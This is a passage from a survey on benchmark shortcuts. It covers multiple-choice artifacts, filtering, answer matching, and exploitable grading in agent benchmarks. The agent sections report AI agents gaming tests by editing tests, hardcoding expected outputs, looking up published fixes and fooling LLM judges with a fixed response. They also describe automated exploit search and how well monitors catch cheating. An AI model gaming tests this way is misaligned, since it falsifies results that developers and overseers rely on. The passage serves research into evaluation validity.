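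*Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) proposes using the exploitable examples instead of discarding them. The method trains a model only on examples that are easy for a probe and tests it on examples that are hard for the probe. On MultiNLI, with a hypothesis-only probe, RoBERTa-Large scored 68.2% on the hard test after training on the easy 79% of the training set, and 79.7% after training on a random subset of the same size. The difference of 11.5 points estimates how much the model's score drops when its training data favours the shortcut. The method needs a large training set, so it can't be used with many current benchmarks.

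### Flaws that repairs introduce

Rewriting questions can preserve topics that filtering would remove, but it can also introduce mistakes. Balepur and colleagues used BenchMarker to compare two benchmarks with their revised versions. The table gives the share of questions with each problem.

| Revision | Problem | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | More than one correct option | 18 | 4 |
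| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Conspicuous differences in option length | 52 | 43 |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Grammar that doesn't fit between question and options | 68 | 79 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Implausible wrong options | 7 | 17 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | A "wrong" option that is correct | 10 | 22 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Question found online | 45 | 24 |

Language models made these judgments and agreed only moderately with people about writing errors, so the percentages are approximate.

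The MMLU-Pro figures don't establish that machine-written options are worse than human ones, because MMLU-Pro also has more options per question. An MMLU question has three wrong options, and an MMLU-Pro question has up to nine. If each wrong option had the same independent chance of being faulty as in MMLU, the share of questions with an implausible one would rise from 7% to about 20%, and the share with a correct one from 10% to about 27%. The observed increases are smaller, so the number of options alone could explain them.

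Faulty options make a benchmark look harder than it is. The ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. If an extra 12% of the questions had two correct options, and a model that would otherwise answer them correctly picked between the two at random, it would lose about 6 points, over a third of the difference.

Asking a language model to repair the questions does not reliably help. When Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the errors that BenchMarker had found in TruthfulQA, the share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the questions gained a new error.

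Ovcharov rewrote the wrong options in the judges' exam, and the model's score without the question fell to 16.8%, well below chance. A score below chance also reveals a pattern. Ruling out the option the model picks and guessing among the other three would give 27.7%, and a trained probe might do much better, as in the video experiment by Shin and colleagues.

Writing errors can also distort comparisons between models. When Balepur and colleagues removed the questions with two or more errors, some of the ten models moved up or down the ranking by as many as two places, more than random removal would explain. Removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the ranking. On this evidence, a repair that replaces shortcuts with badly written options could make a ranking less reliable.

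### Evidence that filtering helps

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from the same exam that showed its limits, where filtering with Haiku worked well for models that were not much stronger than Haiku. On the items that Ovcharov removed because of Haiku's answers, eleven of the twelve other models in the main comparison scored between 52% and 79% without seeing the question, so one small model had identified items that nearly all the others could exploit too. On the retained items, ten of the twelve scored no more than 1.5 points above what their letter preferences alone would give them.

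Another way to evaluate a filter is to train on the cleaned data and test on different data. When Namjoo and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA-476, five of nine classifiers did better on questions that reverse TruthfulQA's style. The smaller size of the dataset doesn't explain the improvement. The classifier built on SmolLM2-1.7B scored 63.4% after training on the cleaned set, but averaged only 40.4% after training on random subsets of 476 pairs. On 131 questions written without regard to style, none of the nine classifiers' scores changed significantly, so the filter did not noticeably damage what they had learned about truth. The reversed-style test was favourable to the filter, because it reversed the same features that the filter had balanced.

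Results on other datasets are mixed. Phang and colleagues cite the finding by Le Bras and colleagues that models trained on AFLite-filtered data generalise better to data from other sources. Reif and Schwartz cite later studies in which training on filtered data did not necessarily help.

Researchers also use stable model rankings as evidence. TruthfulQA-476 ranks models in much the same order as the full benchmark, and each of the 37 categories keeps at least one question. This suggests the smaller benchmark still measures something similar, but doesn't show that it measures truthfulness better. If some models had gained more than others from the shortcut, a successful filter should have changed the ranking. A better test would compare both rankings with an independent measure of truthfulness, such as free-form answers graded by people.

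### Replacing multiple choice with answer matching

Designers can also remove a shortcut by changing the question format. Ovcharov ran the choices-only test on LEXam, another law benchmark, and found that models scored at chance. LEXam's options are short references such as "i and iii", which point to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

Chandak and colleagues go further and remove the options. In answer matching, the tested model receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model, the matcher, receives the question, this answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers are equivalent. For a numerical answer, it allows a relative error of less than 1%. Because the matcher doesn't need to solve the question, its task is easier than judging an answer without a reference.

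To compare methods of evaluation, the researchers measured how well each one agreed with reliable grading of the model's own answers. Plain percentage agreement can mislead. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time. They therefore used Scott's $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

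Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares of answers that the two graders mark correct. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance.

The first comparison tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems with free-form answers that a program can check.

| Method | Agreement with the program ($\pi$) |
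|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option the model finds likeliest as a continuation | 0.07 |

The 0.26 means that choosing the right option was only weakly related to producing the right answer, not that the multiple-choice grading was faulty. In 85% of the mismatches, the model chose the right option but failed to produce the answer by itself.

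MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the highest-quality part of GPQA, have answers in ordinary language that no simple program can check. Two researchers therefore graded about 800 responses from four models on each benchmark by comparing them with the reference answers. When language models did the same comparison, the larger recent ones agreed with a human grader about as well as the two researchers agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple-choice scoring and model judging without a reference answer agreed with the human grades much less.

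Changing the format also lowered scores by more than 20 points on the GPQA-Diamond questions suitable for free-form answers, and it changed the ranking of several models on both benchmarks. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter responses when they had no options to compare. The rankings barely changed when the researchers used a different matcher.

Without answer options, a model can't look for the longest one, pick the odd one out, eliminate implausible ones or substitute each into an equation, but it can still use shortcuts in the rest of the input. The numerical questions in VSI-Bench never had options, yet a blind model gained more from training on them than on the multiple-choice ones. If the correct number of chairs were two, a matcher would accept "two" whether or not the model had watched the video. Answer matching also doesn't show whether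 a model worked out an answer or remembered it from its training data.

A model trained to score well on answer matching might also learn to exploit the matcher by giving vague answers or listing several possibilities. Chandak and colleagues instructed their matcher to accept responses that contain more information than the reference, including additional correct answers. They did not test whether models learn to exploit this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores too, so that a model that does well only on answer matching raises suspicion.

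The method also needs questions with one correct answer, apart from differences in wording. Many multiple-choice questions are unclear about what kind of answer is wanted unless the reader sees the options. When the researchers removed the unsuitable questions, they lost more than half of the total, and the share from science and mathematics grew while the shares from law, psychology and history shrank. Converting an existing benchmark therefore also filters it, with the same risk to coverage. Chandak and colleagues expect that writing new questions with one short answer will be easier than writing better wrong options. For tasks such as translation, summarising and programming, where many answers can be good, they suggest other methods, such as grading against a list of criteria or running the code.

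## Benchmarks for agents, where the shortcut lies in the grading

An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Benchmarks for agents include tasks such as repairing a bug or changing a flight booking. The agent acts in an environment, and a program or another language model then scores the result. Hiding part of the input often won't help a designer find the shortcut, because it lies in the grading. The tests may accept wrong solutions, the agent may have access to the answer, or the judge may reward something other than good work.

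Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. They built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from these requirements and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. One of the ten was SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real bugs from GitHub and the grader runs a set of tests. Agents could pass without a correct repair on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, its hand-checked edition.

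The earlier definition of cheatability needs one change. It limited what a model could see, whereas here the limit is on what the agent does. Let $\Pi_0$ be the strategies that are open to a tested agent but skip the intended work, and let $r_i(\pi)$ be the score that the grader gives strategy $\pi$ on task $i$. Then:

$$C = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_0} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(\pi)$$

Any single strategy still gives only a lower bound.

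### Agents that do nothing

The simplest probe is an agent that takes no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues considered such an agent on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks only that the environment is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. It therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%.

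The do-nothing score works like a frequency baseline. It doesn't show that the GPT-4o agent was useless, because that agent may have succeeded on different tasks. Reporting scores separately for possible and impossible requests would show whether it did, since a do-nothing agent would score 100% on the impossible requests and zero on the rest.

Another trivial agent replies with the entire database. It passes a further 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, because the grader only checks whether the reply contains a certain piece of text. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". Together with loose text matching, this inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

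Suspiciously high scores from ordinary agents can also reveal a flaw. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. Agents kept passing the tests for one type of attack, and the researchers found that a mistake in the set-up let them pass without carrying out the attack. Fixing it lowered success rates by 10%. Grading errors can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points.

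### A constant answer for the judge

When a language model does the grading, the equivalent probe is to submit the same response to every instruction. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested such a "null model" on three benchmarks of open-ended instructions. The null model achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, all top-ranked results. The AlpacaEval win rate was already corrected for answer length, so correcting for that known bias did not prevent the exploit.

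The fixed response was a deliberate attempt to cheat, so these figures measure how high an attacker can score. A designer should also test a harmless fixed response, such as "I don't know". Its score measures how much unearned credit the judge gives a model that isn't trying to fool it, and could be low even if the cheating response scores high. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist calls for evidence that a judge is accurate and consistent, agrees with people, and resists manipulation.

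### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered coding tasks so that any pass is illegitimate. A language model changed the tests to contradict the written specification, in one of two ways:

- **One-off:** one test expects a wrong value, such as 5 where the specification implies 4.
- **Conflicting:** the tests demand both values at once.

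The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and not to change the tests. An agent that obeys them therefore fails the tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

The researchers made 103 tasks of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 of each kind from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that both the original correct fix and an empty one failed the altered tests, and discarded any task where either one passed. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they could not run this check there.

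GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tests and returned the expected outputs. Agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, perhaps because even cheating on a hard task requires understanding the code.

The cheating rate also depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the agent could give up.

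| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions to stop and report faulty tests | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 92 → 1 |
| Same | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 66 → 54 |
| Same | SWE-bench, conflicting | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 → 50 |
| An option to flag the task for a person and quit | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 54 → 9 |
| Same | SWE-bench, conflicting | o3 | 49 → 12 |

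None of these changes altered the tests, so the possible exploits were the same before and after. ImpossibleBench measures how readily a model cheats in a given set-up, not cheatability. A cheating rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that a benchmark is secure. Nor does a rate of 76% mean that three quarters of a model's passes on the original SWE-bench are false, because agents on the original tasks can succeed honestly and normally can't see or edit the tests. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored those scores but still allowed exploits that don't involve editing the tests.

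### Automated search for exploits

Estimating how easily a benchmark can be cheated requires searching for the best exploit. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a coding agent that automates this search. It maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, scans for eight known types of flaw, then writes an exploit and improves it until it works on as many tasks as possible. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point without solving the tasks, and it can use only information and actions available to a tested model.

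BenchJack's exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, a mixture of tasks, where the exploit worked on less than 90% of them. The table lists the one or two main flaws behind each benchmark's result.

| Main flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
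| The grader trusts results that the agent can influence | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| The agent can reach the answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| The grader executes material from the agent | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Text matching is too loose | WebArena |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-Bench |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most affecting either a single task or every task in a benchmark. One flaw in the shared grading software can therefore matter more than dozens of weak tests in individual tasks.

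Such figures are lower bounds, because a later audit may find a stronger exploit. A Berkeley audit's exploit scored 73% on OSWorld, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), and a month later BenchJack exceeded 90% on the same benchmark.

Wang, Li and colleagues also had a second coding agent repair the flaws. The original exploits almost stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones. The first repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. The researchers repeated the cycle three times on those four, much as adversarial filtering retrains its probe after each change. The share that BenchJack could exploit fell below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The other benchmarks had deeper problems that require a redesign, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

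### Auditing one task at a time

Other auditors check each task for mistakes. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well the tests in Terminal-Bench 2 covered its command-line tasks. The model flagged 15 tasks. Manual review confirmed ten of them, while two were false alarms and three were too specialised for the reviewer to judge. The benchmark's designers had been unusually careful, spending an average of three hours of human review on each task and using an agent instructed to cheat. BenchJack still found an exploit that worked on nearly every Terminal-Bench task, because it used a flaw in the tasks' shared environment.

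*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such audit. Its AI agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 20.6% for agent tasks and 14.1% for coding tasks. To check the agent's reliability, the researchers compared its findings with repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had made independently. The agent had found 14 of the 21 problems the maintainers repaired.

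The 25.7% includes missing instructions, broken environments and tests that reject correct solutions, all of which lower an honest agent's score, so it does not estimate how easily agents can cheat. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%, so on these two benchmarks the flaws lowered scores more than they raised them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a similar tool, which looks for contradictions among the files that define a task. A designer measuring shortcuts should count the tests that accept wrong solutions separately from those that reject correct ones.

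### How often agents take the shortcut

An exploit may work on every task even if no tested agent has used it. To find out whether agents do use exploits, researchers have to read records of real runs. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain did this for Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own coding models. A language model examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, without knowing which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent had looked up the published fix instead of working it out.

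Jain then removed the projects' histories and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were lookups, it looked up the answer on about 55% of all the tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points without internet access, so it could evidently have solved most of those tasks itself. The 14-point drop is a better estimate of how much the lookups inflated the score, although blocking the internet may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation.

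The 63% depends on the model that read the records. ImpossibleBench can test such monitors because every pass on its tasks is a known case of cheating. Language models caught 86–89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

Counts also depend on what researchers classify as cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt only if the agent carried out the action and its commands reveal the purpose. This includes attempts that were blocked or that the agent later reversed. An agent's written reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because models differ greatly in how much of it they show. The count excludes runs in which the benchmark's developers told the agent to look for exploits, because those runs are evidence about the benchmark, not about how agents normally behave.

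### Changing the format but not the task

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. Developers now use coding agents to improve harnesses automatically, with the benchmark score as the target. They usually check the result on held-out tasks, but like any random split, this check misses harness rules that exploit a pattern found throughout the benchmark.

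*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, which asks questions about 697 US Treasury documents. More than half of the questions mention a scale such as millions. In the documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table. An optimized harness could include an instruction to look for units just above a table, which would also work on held-out questions.

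Their method, CHASE, changes the format while keeping the questions, answers and evidence the same:

1. One coding agent, the Proposer, edits the harness to raise the score.
2. Another, the Challenger, looks for a change of format that removes as much of the improvement as possible. It might reorder the fields in a tool's output or return search results in a different layout.
3. A program checks that the change has left the tasks intact.
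4. The researchers confirm the loss on new tasks. The Proposer's later versions then have to keep their improvement under that format as well.

The measure compares gains over the initial harness $H_0$, because a new format may make the tasks harder for any harness. If $R_b(H)$ is the score of harness $H$ under format $b$, the gain is $G_b(H) = R_b(H) - R_b(H_0)$. The loss is

$$\Delta_b(H) = G_{\text{released}}(H) - G_b(H)$$

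On a selection of 21 hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the harness from an existing method, HarnessEvolve, gained 8.57 points in the released format and 3.81 in a changed one, a loss of 4.76. The CHASE harness gained 11.43 and 10.48, a loss of 0.95. With so few tasks, each one is worth 4.76 points, so the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. The result is clearer on Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark with known shortcuts. With the shortcuts removed, the CHASE harness scored 38.30% and the HarnessEvolve one 18.27%.

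Whether the rule about units is a shortcut depends on what OfficeQA should measure. An analyst who reads Treasury documents every day would learn the same rule and be right to use it. The rule becomes a problem if developers cite the score as evidence that an agent can handle office documents in general.

### PostTrainBench and copying from a stronger model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ten hours to fine-tune a small model for a given test. The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the grading or submit a different model. A language model checks each run, and a run that breaks the rules on training data or model choice gets the untrained model's score. The checks found 23 cases of suspected contamination. Twelve were in the 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, which also had the highest average score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

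shash42 considers training on a stronger model's written reasoning a shortcut, but it breaks none of these rules. The alternatives are hard to use within the benchmark's limits. For instance, reinforcement learning on the health and creative-writing tests needs a judge during training, which would be difficult to fit on the same processor.

Rank and colleagues, however, treat distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) as one of the advances that the benchmark should detect, because they think an agent will probably need it, reinforcement learning or a new method to get near the scores of the official versions from the models' developers. Those versions averaged 51.1%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 23.2% for the best agent's models (27.9% in the conference version of *PostTrainBench*). Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30% just by teaching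 the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

The paper's baseline supports the point about formatting. The untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt contained a few solved examples, 10.6 points more than without them. This increase is about two thirds of the gain the best agent achieved in ten hours.

Distillation takes skill. An agent has to find suitable data, filter it and complete the training on time, and engineers who build small models do the same work. If the score is meant to measure ordinary engineering ability, copying from a stronger model is a legitimate part of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, interprets the score roughly this way, as "broad post-training competence". But if the score is meant to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, shash42's objection holds, and scores could rise simply because someone had put a better model's reasoning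 online. Researchers are already building systems specifically for this kind of task, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares several of them on the benchmark.

The designers could measure how much of the agents' score depends on distillation by running the same agents twice, once with the open web and once with a fixed collection of data that contains no outputs from stronger models. The difference between the scores would estimate the contribution of distillation, and the second score would be better evidence about self-improvement.
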